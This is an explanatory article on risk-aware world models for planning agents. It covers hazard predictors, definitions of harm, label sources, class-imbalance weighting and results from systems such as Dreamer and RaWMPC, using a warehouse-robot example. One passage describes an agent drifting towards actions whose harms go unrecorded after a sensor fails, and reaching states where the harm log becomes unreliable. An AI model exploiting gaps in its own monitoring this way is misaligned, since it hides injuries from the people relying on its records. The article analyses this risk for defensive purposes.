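# Risk-aware world models for planning agents

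## What a risk-aware world model is

A world model is a learned model that predicts the consequences of an agent's actions. An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses what to do next, such as a robot, a vehicle or a language model that operates software. The agent can run the world model forward to compare the likely results of several actions before taking any of them. A risk-aware world model also estimates the probability that an action will lead to a specified harm, so the agent can avoid or refuse dangerous actions. This is most clearly useful where trial and error is unacceptable, such as when a robot would have to collide with something to learn about collisions.

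In this invented example, a warehouse robot has to bring a crate to the loading dock and makes one decision per second. The short route runs past tables where people pack boxes and takes 14 steps; the long route goes around the storage racks and takes 19. The harmful event, the yes-or-no outcome whose probability the model has to predict, is a collision with a person within 20 steps. The horizon, the number of future steps over which the model predicts, is therefore long enough to cover either route. Suppose the model predicts a probability of 4 percent for the short route and 0.5 percent for the long one, and the warehouse accepts at most 1 percent. The planner, the procedure that compares candidate action sequences and chooses one, then picks the long route, which takes five seconds longer.

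### States, observations and predictions

The usual mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov decision process. The state $s_t$ is everything at step $t$ that affects what happens next, such as the position and speed of the robot and of every person nearby. The action $a_t$ is what the agent does, for example turn, drive on or stop. A transition rule $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each possible next state, and "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A reward $r_t$ scores progress on the task. Safety research often adds a separate cost $c_t$, here 1 on a step with a collision and 0 otherwise, because enough saved time could outweigh an injury if reward and cost were combined into one sum.

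The robot never sees the full state. A packer behind a rack is part of the state $s_t$ but doesn't appear in the camera image, the observation $o_t$. The partially observed form of the process adds a rule for how states produce observations, and the agent has to act on its history of past observations and actions, $h_t = (o_{\leq t}, a_{<t})$.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey that cites 163 works, define a world model for this setting in two parts. An encoder compresses the history into a latent state, a compact internal summary:

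$$z_t = e_\theta(h_t)$$

A predictive distribution then gives probabilities for what follows an action:

$$p_\theta(d_t, c_t, r_t, o_{t+1}, z_{t+1} \mid a_t, z_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the learned parameters and $d_t$ marks events such as a collision or the end of a task. Few models predict all five quantities. To look further ahead, the system feeds the predicted latent state back in with the next action and repeats, which yields a rollout, one imagined future. The hazard predictor is the part of the model that maps a latent state, and sometimes an action, to a probability of the harmful event. For the warehouse robot the target is

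$$P(d_t = 1 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } d_{t+19} = 1 \mid z_t, a_{t:t+19}),$$

with $d = 1$ on any step that brings a collision.

The latent state is a summary, and the hazard predictor cannot use information that the summary omits. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a variable that determines which action is safe. For example, the predicted delivery time is the same for an empty aisle and for an aisle where someone is kneeling behind a crate.

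The forecast is subject to two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the environment and remains however much data anyone collects. For example, no quantity of records would settle whether a packer will step back from the table as the robot passes. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge. If the robot meets a forklift in a building whose records contain none, the forecast will be poor, but a few hundred logged encounters with forklifts would improve it. Models have had trouble with both kinds. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) lists failure to represent several possible futures and overconfidence outside the training data among the obstacles to planning with learned models.

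### Three uses of a world model

PlaNet, the agent that Hafner and colleagues built in the same work, plans with its model at run time. It learned simulated control tasks from images and has no policy (a learned rule that maps situations directly to actions). At each step, its planner draws a batch of random action sequences, produces a rollout for each, adds up the predicted rewards and keeps the best-scoring sequences. It then draws a new batch around those and repeats this several times. The agent executes only the first action of the resulting plan before planning again from the next observation, a scheme called model-predictive control. Because the agent plans with the model before every action, a hazard estimate can immediately rule out a route.

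An agent can also learn a policy from imagined experience, as Dreamer does in *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019). Dreamer starts from situations in its past experience and generates short imagined trajectories in latent space. One network selects the actions, and a second estimates the rewards beyond the horizon. Training then adjusts the first network towards actions with higher predicted value. Dreamer averaged a score of 823 on 20 visual control tasks after five million environment steps, compared with 332 for PlaNet. The finished policy is fast because it can act without running the model. However, Wang and colleagues warn that it can retain biases from the imagined experience, and by then the agent is no longer using forecasts to screen out bad actions.

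Finally, a world model can judge actions that something else proposes. In *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a separate policy proposes several plans, the world model simulates each, and a scoring step picks one to execute. In a task where the agent had to identify a partly hidden object, a vision-language model working alone was right 50.27 percent of the time. Adding a commercial video generator as the world model raised accuracy to 64.79 percent and cut the steps per episode from 6.24 to 4.06. A safety filter, a run-time check that passes a proposed action or replaces it with a safer one, can use a world model in the same way. Wang and colleagues argue that the value of such a judge depends on its independence from the system it judges. If both learned from the same records, both will lack information about anything missing from those records, such as forklifts.

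### From Dyna to the systems of 2026

Learned planning models are older than deep learning. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1990) described Dyna, a class of systems that alternate between acting in the world and practising on a learned model of it. In a navigation task, one Dyna system learned by trial and error while planning routes with a model it was still learning. The abstract of *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* already describes planning with "ofttimes incorrect" world models.

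PlaNet brought planning of this kind to camera images by predicting in a compact latent space. A year later, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which discards more detail. MuZero predicts only the reward, the value of a position and the move to play, and its internal state doesn't have to match the real one. It matched AlphaZero, a program supplied with the rules, at Go, chess and shogi. Leaving out detail is an advantage in a board game, but in a warehouse, a model of this type would represent a person only to the extent that the person affected the reward.

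*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) presented a more general version of Dreamer, which used fixed settings on more than 150 tasks and was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) then introduced Dreamer 4, which obtained diamonds after learning entirely from recorded play. The task takes over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, which the agent practised only inside its world model. The paper gives safety as one reason for this approach, since letting a half-trained robot experiment in the physical world is often dangerous. But the safety of a policy that has never acted outside its model depends on whether the recordings included the dangerous cases or the model can predict them correctly without having been trained on them.

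By 2026 companies were building world models as general-purpose products. Nvidia's open model DreamDojo learned from 44,000 hours of first-person human video before engineers adapted it to particular robots. The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training* reports that it runs at 10 frames per second and stays stable for over a minute. In June Nvidia followed with Cosmos 3, which IT-Online's *NVIDIA launches open frontier foundation model for physical AI* (2026) presents as both a simulator and a base for robot policies. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* describes those policies as "world action models", which predict the coming video and the robot's actions jointly. If one network both proposes an action and forecasts its result, it is hard to get the independence that makes the forecast useful for judging the action.

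### Why average accuracy does not make behaviour safe

Suppose the warehouse log holds 10,000 trips, 20 of which ended in a collision. A hazard predictor that always predicts "no collision" is right on 99.8 percent of trips but misses all 20 collisions. Because harm is rare, any score that averages over all trips will hide this failure.

The size of an error is a poor guide to its importance as well. If the true risk on the short route is 4 percent and the model predicts 7.2, the robot takes the long route regardless. An equally large error in the other direction gives 0.8 percent, which is under the limit, and the robot drives past the packing tables. Wang and colleagues call the second kind of mistake a decision-critical error and define a test for it:

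$$\mathrm{DCE}(M, M') = \mathbf{1}\left[G(M, z_t, \mathcal{A}_t) \neq G(M', z_t, \mathcal{A}_t)\right]$$

$M$ is a reference model, $M'$ is an altered one, and $\mathcal{A}_t$ is the set of candidate plans. $G$ lists the safety-relevant relations that a model implies, such as which plans are admissible and which is safest. The result is 1 if any of these relations differs between $M$ and $M'$, and 0 otherwise. The result depends on the planner, the limit and the candidates, so the same error can be harmless in one system and critical in another.

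Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a model can predict accurately and still lead to poor decisions. They took a trained model of cartpole, a simulated cart that has to balance a pole, with which the planner earned a reward of 176. Then they searched for small changes to the model's last layer that would lower the reward, with a penalty for any loss of predictive likelihood (the probability that the model assigns to what happened next). The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood slightly improved. Because they searched for this result deliberately, it proves only that such models exist. Their survey of ordinary training runs is more informative. Across 1,000 cartpole models and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot, likelihood on data from the whole range of states had no clear relation to reward, though on data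 from expert runs, better likelihood tended to go with higher reward. Both experiments measured reward rather than harm, but a planner that minimises harm relies on the model's forecasts in the same way.

Errors are also not spread at random over the plans an agent chooses. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) notes that an agent may seek out the few states where an accurate model is wrong, which is a problem with how the agent chooses plans.

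Recent video models can mislead in a new way, because a convincing picture is easy to mistake for a correct forecast. Zhang and colleagues found that visual quality did not guarantee task success, and that how faithfully a model responded to the agent's actions mattered more. In *WorldArena* (2026), a benchmark of models for robots, the commercial generators Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 had the highest visual scores but showed limited gains on the measures specific to robot tasks. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) concludes that visual plausibility is a weak proxy for usefulness in control, and *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reserves its top grade, "actionable", for models whose predictions produce measurable downstream gains. Task success is a much better proxy for safety than image quality, but it is not the same as safety.

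Models that predict in text also handle some outcomes better than others. *GlobeBench* (2026) tested 20 of them and found that they passed 53.16 percent of the items in which the agent's last action failed or was blocked, but only 16.16 percent of those in which it succeeded. A single average would hide this difference. The low score on successful actions matters for safety because a command that deletes the wrong folder usually runs without error.

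### How an error becomes an accident

Wang and colleagues divide how such a system works into six stages to show how a wrong forecast can lead to an injury. The warehouse failures in the table are illustrations.

| Stage | What happens there | A failure in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Data and observations | The system gathers training records and sensor readings | No record shows a person kneeling behind a crate |
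| State and memory | The encoder turns the history into a latent state | A packer walks behind a rack and drops out of the latent state |
| Dynamics and imagination | The model predicts the results of each action | The model predicts that a loaded robot brakes as quickly as an empty one |
| Evaluation and planning | The planner scores the futures and picks a plan | The cost counts collisions but ignores crates that fall on people |
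| Action and control | The motors carry out the plan | The brake command arrives half a second late |
| Feedback and update | The system logs the outcome and may retrain | An operator stops the robot, and the log credits the robot's own plan |

An error at one stage can pass through all the later ones. Wang and colleagues write this as a chain of changes that starts from a source of risk $r$:

$$r \to \text{latent state } z_t \to \text{forecast } p_\theta \to \text{estimated safety cost } \hat{J}_c \to \text{ranking of plans} \to \text{action } a_t \to \text{harm} \to \text{new data } \mathcal{D}_{t+1}$$

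When the latent state no longer represents the packer, the model forecasts a clear aisle. This lowers the estimated safety cost of the short route, so that route moves up the ranking and the robot takes it. If a collision follows, it enters $\mathcal{D}_{t+1}$, the data from which the system learns next, perhaps with the wrong explanation. Some accidents don't involve all of these steps, since a late brake command can cause a collision even when the forecast is correct.

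Wang and colleagues attribute a failure to the earliest stage at which a safety-relevant fault occurred. If the model mispredicts the outcome of a manoeuvre because its training data contain no example of it, the fault lies in the data, even though the error first appears in the forecast. If the forecast was right but the planner did not account for the risk, the fault lies in planning, and a better world model would not have helped. The collision alone does not show which stage failed, so an investigator also needs the observations, the latent states, the predictions for the rejected plans, and the commands as the motors executed them. Few published experiments report this whole chain from prediction to consequence, which Wang and colleagues name as a main limitation of their evidence. Where the first fault cannot be identified from a study, they leave the cause unresolved.

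## Defining the harmful event and collecting examples of it

Before engineers can train a hazard predictor, they have to decide which outcomes count as harm and then find examples. Defining the warehouse event as a collision with a person within 20 steps already involves several decisions, such as leaving out damage to crates and counting a bruise the same as a broken leg.

### What kind of event to predict

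The simplest choice is to make harm a property of a state. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, give an example in which the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to harm is, for a single model of the world,

$$P(H=1 \mid s,a)=\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,P_{\text{harm}}(H=1 \mid s').$$

The world model supplies the first factor, the probability of each next state $s'$, and the definition of harm supplies the second, the probability that $s'$ is harmful. Because the factors are separate, a team can change its definition of harm without retraining the world model.

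Some harms can't be identified from a single state. If a state records only positions, a robot resting against someone's leg looks the same as one that has just hit it at speed, so the harm has to be defined on the transition. Blocking a fire exit for ten minutes has to be defined on the whole trajectory. Engineers can often make such harms identifiable from a single state by adding a variable, such as speed or a timer for the blocked exit, but the latent state then has to preserve that variable.

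Anyone can later check the predicted probability of a yes-or-no event against counts, which is a good reason to prefer such events to graded scores. If severity matters, a team can define two events, such as "any contact" and "an injury that needs treatment", and give each its own limit.

The horizon matters as well. With a horizon of one second, the warehouse model would predict a collision only when it was too late to brake. If the horizon were very long, the label would link an action to events it had little effect on, and forecast errors would accumulate. A risk limit also means little without a stated horizon. Bengio and colleagues calculate that a 10 percent chance of harm per action becomes about 93 percent over 25 actions.

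### Harm compared with an alternative

So far, harm has depended only on what happens, but many people would also consider what would have happened otherwise. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The second cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Both have a survival rate of 80 percent, so a hazard predictor for the event "the patient dies" would give them the same risk. But the first treatment kills no one, while half of the patients killed by the second, or 10 percent of all patients treated, would have recovered untreated.

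To capture the difference, Richens and colleagues compare the actual outcome with the outcome under a default action $\bar a$, such as giving no treatment. Leaving out the patient's background, the harm of action $a$ with outcome $y$ is

$$h(a,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^* \mid a,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(y^*)-U(y)\},$$

where $U$ is the value of an outcome to the patient and $y^*$ is an outcome that the default could have produced. In their model of doses for the drug aripiprazole, a dose slightly below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90 percent and gave up only 2 percent of the benefit. They also prove, under mild conditions, that any objective based only on actions and actual outcomes will favour needlessly harmful actions after some change in the environment, even if the agent retrains.

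No dataset contains the outcomes of both actions for the same patient. An ordinary world model predicts the outcome of each action separately, and the formula also requires a model of the joint distribution of the two outcomes. A simulator can provide this by replaying the same random draws with a different action, but the answer is only as accurate as the simulator.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives a hard case for comparing the definitions. A self-driving car detects a stationary car that it is on course to hit in 8 seconds. Its driver, Bob, may need 10 seconds to respond to an alert, so the system steers into the safety fence without alerting him, and Bob is injured. If the system had done nothing, both drivers would have suffered much worse injuries. Bob claims that he could have swerved around the stationary car if the system had alerted him. The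 paper assigns a value of 1 to no injury, 0.5 to hitting the fence and 0 to hitting the stationary car.

| Definition | Fence compared with doing nothing | Fence compared with an alert, if Bob is right |
|---|---|---|
| Plain event: "Bob suffers an injury" | Both count as harm | Only the fence counts as harm |
| Richens and colleagues | Harm of 0 | Harm of 0.5 |
| Beckers and colleagues | Harm, but not strict harm | Strict harm |

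The plain event does badly in the first comparison because it does not distinguish a moderate injury from a terrible one. The formula of Richens and colleagues gives zero harm there, since the default action would have left Bob worse off. Beckers and colleagues start from a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action, and here that level is no injury. An action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and caused this outcome rather than a better one. Their test of causation allows other facts to be held fixed. If we hold fixed that the car never hit the stationary vehicle, Bob would have been uninjured without the fence, so steering into it harmed him. It did not strictly harm him, because strict harm also requires that the alternative would not actually have turned out worse, and doing nothing would have been worse for Bob.

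Neither definition settles the dispute between Bob and the manufacturer, which is about whether an alert belongs among the options. Beckers and colleagues say they intend their analysis only to state the disagreement precisely. They object to measuring harm against a default action because the default itself can then never cause harm, even when a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition is too hard to compute except in simple models with few variables. The difficulty of computation seems the more serious objection for a planner that works with a learned latent state and has to decide within a second.

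A planner can handle the fence case without either definition if it predicts severe injury as a separate event and its candidate actions include both doing nothing and alerting the driver. This doesn't work for the two treatments, because their outcomes have equal probabilities and differ only in who would have survived anyway. Bengio and colleagues leave the definition of harm open and require only that it be a binary event.

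### Limits on cost and limits on probability

Once a team has defined its events, it can limit either their expected total cost or the probability that one occurs:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]\le C \qquad\text{or}\qquad P(d_t=1\text{ for some }t)\le\delta.$$

A limit on total cost and a limit on the probability of injury can give different results. Suppose that each second of scraping against a rack costs 1 and an injury costs 10. A robot that scrapes harmlessly along a rack for ten seconds then has the same total cost as one that injures a packer. A cost limit treats the two plans alike, whereas a 1 percent limit on the probability of injury allows the first and rejects the second. Raising the cost of an injury to 1,000 doesn't solve the problem, because a 1 percent chance of injury then has the same expected cost as the scrape.

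A limit on expected cost is equivalent to a limit on the probability of the harmful event if the cost is 1 on the step where the event first occurs and 0 on every other step. If the cost is instead 1 for every second of contact, a 1 percent chance of a ten-second contact has an expected cost of 0.1, which is ten times the probability of contact.

A recent driving system shows how much depends on the weights. Sun, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware World Model Predictive Control for Generalizable End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, built RaWMPC, which scores each candidate plan by

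$$C=\sum_{k=1}^{H}\eta_k\Big(-D_k+\sum_j\lambda_jE_{k,j}\Big).$$

$D_k$ is the distance gained towards the destination at step $k$, and $E_{k,j}$ is the predicted probability of violation type $j$. The weight $\lambda_j$ is 10 for leaving the lane, 15 for ignoring a traffic sign and 30 for a collision. The factor $\eta_k$ starts at 1 and halves at each step until it reaches one eighth. One unit of distance therefore offsets a 3.3 percent chance of collision at the same step. A collision predicted with certainty at the fourth step only adds 3.75 to the cost, less than the 10 added by leaving the lane immediately. RaWMPC executes the candidate with the lowest cost, and its objective does not limit the probability of a collision.

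### Where the labels come from

Training also requires a label for each example. Sensors are the cheapest source of labels. A contact switch on a bumper is consistent, but it may also fire when the robot crosses a door sill, and it will miss a crate that falls on someone after the robot has passed. Written rules can label any log that contains the measurements they need, but a rule such as "closer than half a metre to a person" would flag a packer calmly loading the robot and miss a robot speeding past someone 60 centimetres away.

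People can judge cases that no one thought to write a rule for. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), one of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights of a quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, and stopped 45 of them because the drone seemed unlikely to pass through a gate. Each of these labels records a person's prediction. A stopped flight gets the same label whether it would have failed or recovered, and stopping it leaves no record of which would have happened.

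People also disagree about what is safe. Feldman and colleagues suggest learning a separate unsafe region from each of two people's labels, then checking how many of each person's unsafe cases fall inside the other's region. If too few do, the system can avoid both regions. But each of their human-labelled datasets has labels from only one researcher, so the experiments don't show how much people usually disagree.

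Language models can label far more cases than people can read. Bengio and colleagues mention using one to specify, "perhaps unreliably", which states are harmful. They consider it impractical to hand-label the many examples that a written safety rule would need. A language-model judge will miss any harm that its input text doesn't mention, and it may treat a log entry as proof that a command succeeded. If the agent runs on a similar model, the judge and the agent may make the same mistakes. Some training schemes also give partial labels to the steps that precede a hazard, which requires even finer judgements.

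Because the warehouse log has only 20 collisions in 10,000 trips, even a small error rate can make most of the collision labels wrong. If a labeller finds all 20 but also marks 1 percent of the safe trips as collisions, about 100 of the 120 collision labels are false, and a model that fits them perfectly will overestimate the average risk sixfold. Missed collisions are more dangerous because they make the model underestimate risk. If the sensors catch only half of the collisions, a route with a true risk of 1.6 percent appears to have a risk of 0.8 percent and passes the 1 percent limit.

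### Harm that occurs and harm that the log records

Suppose the contact switch on the robot's rear bumper breaks, so that the robot can reverse into people without any collision appearing in the log. Bengio and colleagues point out that while the recording works, no amount of data can show whether the label marks collisions or recorded collisions. Once the recording fails, the data support the second interpretation, and a Bayesian learner will tend to shift its belief towards it. Training pushes a neural network that predicts the labels in the same direction, because predicting the unrecorded collisions would raise its training error.

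The planner then makes matters worse. If the model has learned that reversing never leads to a recorded collision, the planner will favour reversing past the packing tables, even without any intention to deceive. Bengio and colleagues also describe an agent that can reach states in which the record becomes unreliable and harm goes unlogged. One response is to count tampering with the record as a harmful event, which would give a cautious system reason to avoid the first instance. The warehouse could also compare its log with a source the robot doesn't influence, such as injury reports from staff.

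### Finding enough examples

At 20 collisions per 10,000 trips, collecting 1,000 examples would take 500,000 trips. Warehouses should not gather data this way, because each example would be a collision with a person.

Near misses are more common than collisions, and existing logs already contain them. But the ratio of near misses to collisions may differ between places, for example because experienced packers may knowingly let a robot pass close by. A model therefore still needs data from some real collisions to convert one rate into the other. Many near misses also end because an operator brakes, so we don't know what the blocked action would have caused.

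Simulated failures injure nobody, and the simulator can label them exactly. RaWMPC uses them to learn about dangerous driving without expert demonstrations. Its training can begin with a warm-up on recorded trips, which make up 10 percent of the training data. These trips contain no violations, so during the warm-up the event predictor learns to always predict "no event". The dangerous examples come later, from the CARLA driving simulator.

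In the simulator, the system repeatedly samples 50 action sequences of ten steps each, predicts their consequences and ranks them by cost. It then executes one, chosen at random from all 50, from the five lowest-cost sequences or from the five highest-cost ones. During training, the share of fully random choices falls from 100 percent to zero, while the share of deliberately bad choices among the rest rises to 30 percent. The good choices also help find errors, because a plan that the model wrongly rates as safe will crash and produce a corrected label. A second network learns to propose plans by imitating those the world model ranks best and moving away from those it ranks worst.

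Sun and colleagues tested RaWMPC on Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 short simulated routes. The driving score combines performance on the route with penalties for violations.

| Version of RaWMPC | Driving score | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 88.31 | 70.48% |
| No recorded trips | 87.34 | 69.62% |
| No deliberately bad choices | 83.86 | 61.74% |
| Random choices only | 70.41 | 46.82% |
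| Horizon of 1 step | 57.85 | 28.64% |
| Horizon of 15 steps instead of 10 | 82.34 | 62.38% |
| No comparison of candidates when driving | 61.35 | 30.98% |

The deliberately bad choices clearly help, and random ones are a poor substitute. The best earlier system in the study, HiP-AD, scored 86.77, only about half a point below RaWMPC without recorded trips. Increasing the share of recorded trips to 30 percent lowered RaWMPC's score to 86.95. Sun and colleagues attribute the drop to the lack of hazards in those trips, which is plausible, though the drop is small.

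The event predictor found 99 percent of pedestrian collisions, but only 52 percent of its pedestrian alarms were correct. It missed 16 percent of collisions with vehicles. After training only in sunshine, the system scored 41.36 in rain and completed 10.83 percent of the routes. This was better than the three other systems tested but still very poor. None of these figures measures collisions per kilometre, so they don't show how many crashes the risky practice prevented. Sun and colleagues leave transferring the system to real cars for future work.

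Feldman and colleagues tried to get by with very few failures. Their method stores the state at which each unsafe flight ended and gives a new state $x$ the score

$$s(x)=\min_{u\in\text{unsafe}}d(u,x)-\min_{v\in\text{safe}}d(v,x),$$

where $d$ measures how different two states are. A low score means that $x$ is closer to a known failure than to known safe flight, and the system raises an alarm below a threshold. The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a method that uses past cases to guarantee a stated error rate if new cases are exchangeable with the old ones. With $N$ failures, the lowest miss rate it can guarantee is $1/(N+1)$, or about 3.8 percent for 25 failures.

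In one simulation, the drone's planner did not know where the obstacles were, and 52 percent of flights crashed. The crashes served as labels, without a human judge. Feldman and colleagues used 25 crashes to add a backup mode that steered towards an earlier safe flight whenever the planned path triggered an alarm, which cut the crash rate to 14 percent. Forbidding the planner to enter the suspected region cut it only to 32 percent, because the drone took new paths and hit the corners of obstacles. With a learned risk predictor that had its own recovery policy, the drone still crashed in 50 percent of flights while the predicted risk was low, though this method was designed for several hundred failures and further practice.

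For the tests with a real drone, a researcher labelled 52 of 100 simulated flights as unsafe, for reasons such as flying too low over a table. The modified drone then made 30 real flights, in which it flew higher over the table and avoided a ladder. Feldman and colleagues compared these flights with simulated flights of the original system, so the size of the improvement in real flight is unknown.

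They also varied which failures the training data included. When all the training flights started in one half of the room, the miss rate rose well above the 5 percent target as more test flights started in the other half. When a quarter of the training flights started in that other half, the miss rate stayed near 5 percent. With so few failures to learn from, having some of each kind mattered more than matching how often each would occur.

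## Training a model that keeps the information danger depends on

Engineers can train the world model and its hazard predictor on a labelled log. Most of the training signal has little to do with danger, because almost every logged step is safe and much of the loss measures how well the model predicts camera images. The model may therefore learn a latent state that predicts the warehouse well but omits a fact needed to predict hazards.

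### A recurrent state-space model, part by part

Dreamer and many safety systems derived from it use a recurrent state-space model. Its latent state $z_t=(m_t,k_t)$ consists of a memory and a code. The memory $m_t$ is a vector that a recurrent network updates at every step from its previous value. The code $k_t$ is a random sample of discrete values that describes what is new in the current observation. Because the model samples the code, two rollouts of the same plan can turn out differently. The version in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* has six learned components. The warehouse robot illustrates what each would do.

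| Component | Form | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence model | $m_t=f(m_{t-1},k_{t-1},a_{t-1})$ | Carries forward that a packer walked behind a rack |
| Encoder | $k_t\sim q(k_t\mid m_t,o_t)$ | Adds what the new camera image shows |
| Dynamics predictor | $\hat k_t\sim p(k_t\mid m_t)$ | Predicts the code without the image |
| Reward predictor | $p(r_t\mid z_t)$ | Predicts progress towards the loading dock |
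| Continue predictor | $p(n_t\mid z_t)$ | Predicts whether the trip goes on ($n_t=1$) or ends |
| Decoder | $p(o_t\mid z_t)$ | Reconstructs the camera image |

On a real trip, the encoder supplies the code. A rollout has no images, so the dynamics predictor supplies it instead.

Training minimises a sum of three losses over the logged steps:

$$\mathcal L=\sum_t\big(\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}+\mathcal L_{\text{dyn}}+0.1\,\mathcal L_{\text{rep}}\big).$$

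The prediction loss is $-\ln p(o_t\mid z_t)-\ln p(r_t\mid z_t)-\ln p(n_t\mid z_t)$. It is small if the model gave a high probability to the image, reward and continuation in the log. The other two losses compare the encoder's distribution over codes with the predicted one, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,p]=\sum_k q(k)\ln\frac{q(k)}{p(k)}$, which is zero when the two agree:

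$$\mathcal L_{\text{dyn}}=\max\big(1,\mathrm{KL}[\mathrm{sg}(q)\,\|\,p]\big),\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{rep}}=\max\big(1,\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(p)]\big).$$

Training treats the quantity inside the stop-gradient operator, sg, as fixed. The dynamics loss therefore moves the prediction towards the encoder's code, while the representation loss moves the code towards the prediction.

The representation loss favours an encoder that leaves out whatever is hard to predict, such as a packer's sudden step backwards. Its low weight of 0.1 limits this effect, and so does its floor of 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), below which the loss is constant and doesn't affect training. For example, if the dynamics predictor gives each of two codes 50 percent, and the encoder gives one of them 90 percent after the image arrives, the divergence is 0.37 nats. Training doesn't penalise that surprise as long as the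 rest of the code is easy to predict. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* explains that complex 3D scenes need strong pressure towards simple codes, while games in which single pixels matter need weak pressure. A warehouse is a complex scene in which a few pixels can matter, such as those showing a hand on the floor.

### Adding a hazard predictor

The continue predictor already estimates the probability of a yes-or-no event, so a hazard predictor can copy its form. A small network computes a score $s_t$ from the latent state and the action, and the logistic function turns the score into a probability, $\hat p_t=1/(1+e^{-s_t})$. The label $y_t$ is 1 if the harmful event followed within the horizon and 0 otherwise. The usual loss is the cross-entropy,

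$$\mathcal L_{\text{haz}}=-y_t\ln\hat p_t-(1-y_t)\ln(1-\hat p_t),\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{haz}}}{\partial s_t}=\hat p_t-y_t.$$

Suppose a share $\pi$ of the training cases with a given latent state and action ended in harm. The average derivative over those cases is $\hat p-\pi$, so training settles at $\hat p=\pi$. This is why engineers can read the output as a probability.

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) added a similar term for predicted safety cost to Dreamer's loss, with the same weight as the image and reward terms. On five simulated navigation tasks with camera input, one version of the agent earned rewards similar to those of LAMBDA, an earlier model-based method, and incurred 94.3 percent less safety cost. SafeDreamer also chooses actions differently from LAMBDA, so the new loss term accounts for only part of the reduction.

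### When one step in 1,000 is harmful

If 1 step in 1,000 is harmful, a model that always predicts "safe" is 99.9 percent accurate, but its cross-entropy loss would be infinite if it gave a harmful step zero probability of harm. The best constant prediction is a 0.001 probability of harm, and training reaches it quickly. If the model starts at 0.5, the 999 safe steps each contribute a derivative of 0.5 and the harmful step contributes −0.5, so the prediction falls. At 0.001, the safe steps together contribute 0.999 and the harmful step contributes −0.999, which cancel.

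From there the model can improve only by learning how harmful situations differ from safe ones, and it has few harmful examples. SafeDreamer trains on batches of 1,024 steps (64 sequences of 16). If harmful steps occurred independently at a rate of 1 in 1,000, 36 percent of such batches would contain none.

A common response is to multiply the loss on harmful steps by a weight $w$. Their derivative becomes $w(\hat p-1)$, so each harmful step has $w$ times as much influence on the network. But this also changes where training settles. Setting the average derivative to zero gives

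$$\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}=w\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

The predicted odds are now $w$ times too high:

| True risk | Prediction with $w=10$ | Prediction with $w=999$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 50% |
| 0.5% | 4.8% | 83% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 91% |
| 4% | 29% | 98% |

With a weight of only 10, the warehouse robot would reject even its long route, because the model would predict a risk of 4.8 percent instead of the true 0.5 percent, and the limit is 1 percent. The weight does not change how the routes rank by risk, so a planner that only looks for the least risky one would still choose correctly. Engineers who need true probabilities can divide the predicted odds by $w$ or recalibrate the output on held-out data.

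Oversampling, which repeats each harmful step $w$ times in the training data, gives the same average gradient and the same distortion. It spreads harmful steps more evenly over the batches, but the network trains repeatedly on the same 20 collisions and may memorise irrelevant details such as the colour of a rack.

Huang and colleagues tried several weights on two tasks and found that weighting unsafe steps more heavily might help reduce cost. They attribute this to the imbalance and recommend tuning the weight for each environment. They judged the weights by the costs the agent later incurred, which is weak evidence of whether its predictions were still calibrated. Even without weighting, a learned cost model can slightly overestimate cost. Huang and colleagues usually set the cost limit to 2 instead of 0 because the estimated cost may stay above zero in a completely safe state, and then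 no plan would meet a limit of 0.

### What each kind of model may leave out

Weighting harmful steps more heavily helps only if the latent state contains information that distinguishes them from safe steps. Families of world models differ in how much information their training forces the latent state to keep.

Reconstructive models such as Dreamer have to rebuild the whole observation, so, as *MuDreamer* (2024) points out, all information about it must pass through the latent state. But the image loss adds up errors over pixels, and a hand that covers 12 pixels of a 64-by-64 image is only 0.3 percent of it, so a reconstruction without the hand may score almost as well. Reconstruction still seems to help. When Huang and colleagues removed it from SafeDreamer on one task, the agent's cost did not decrease. On another task, a larger latent code led to a larger reduction in cost.

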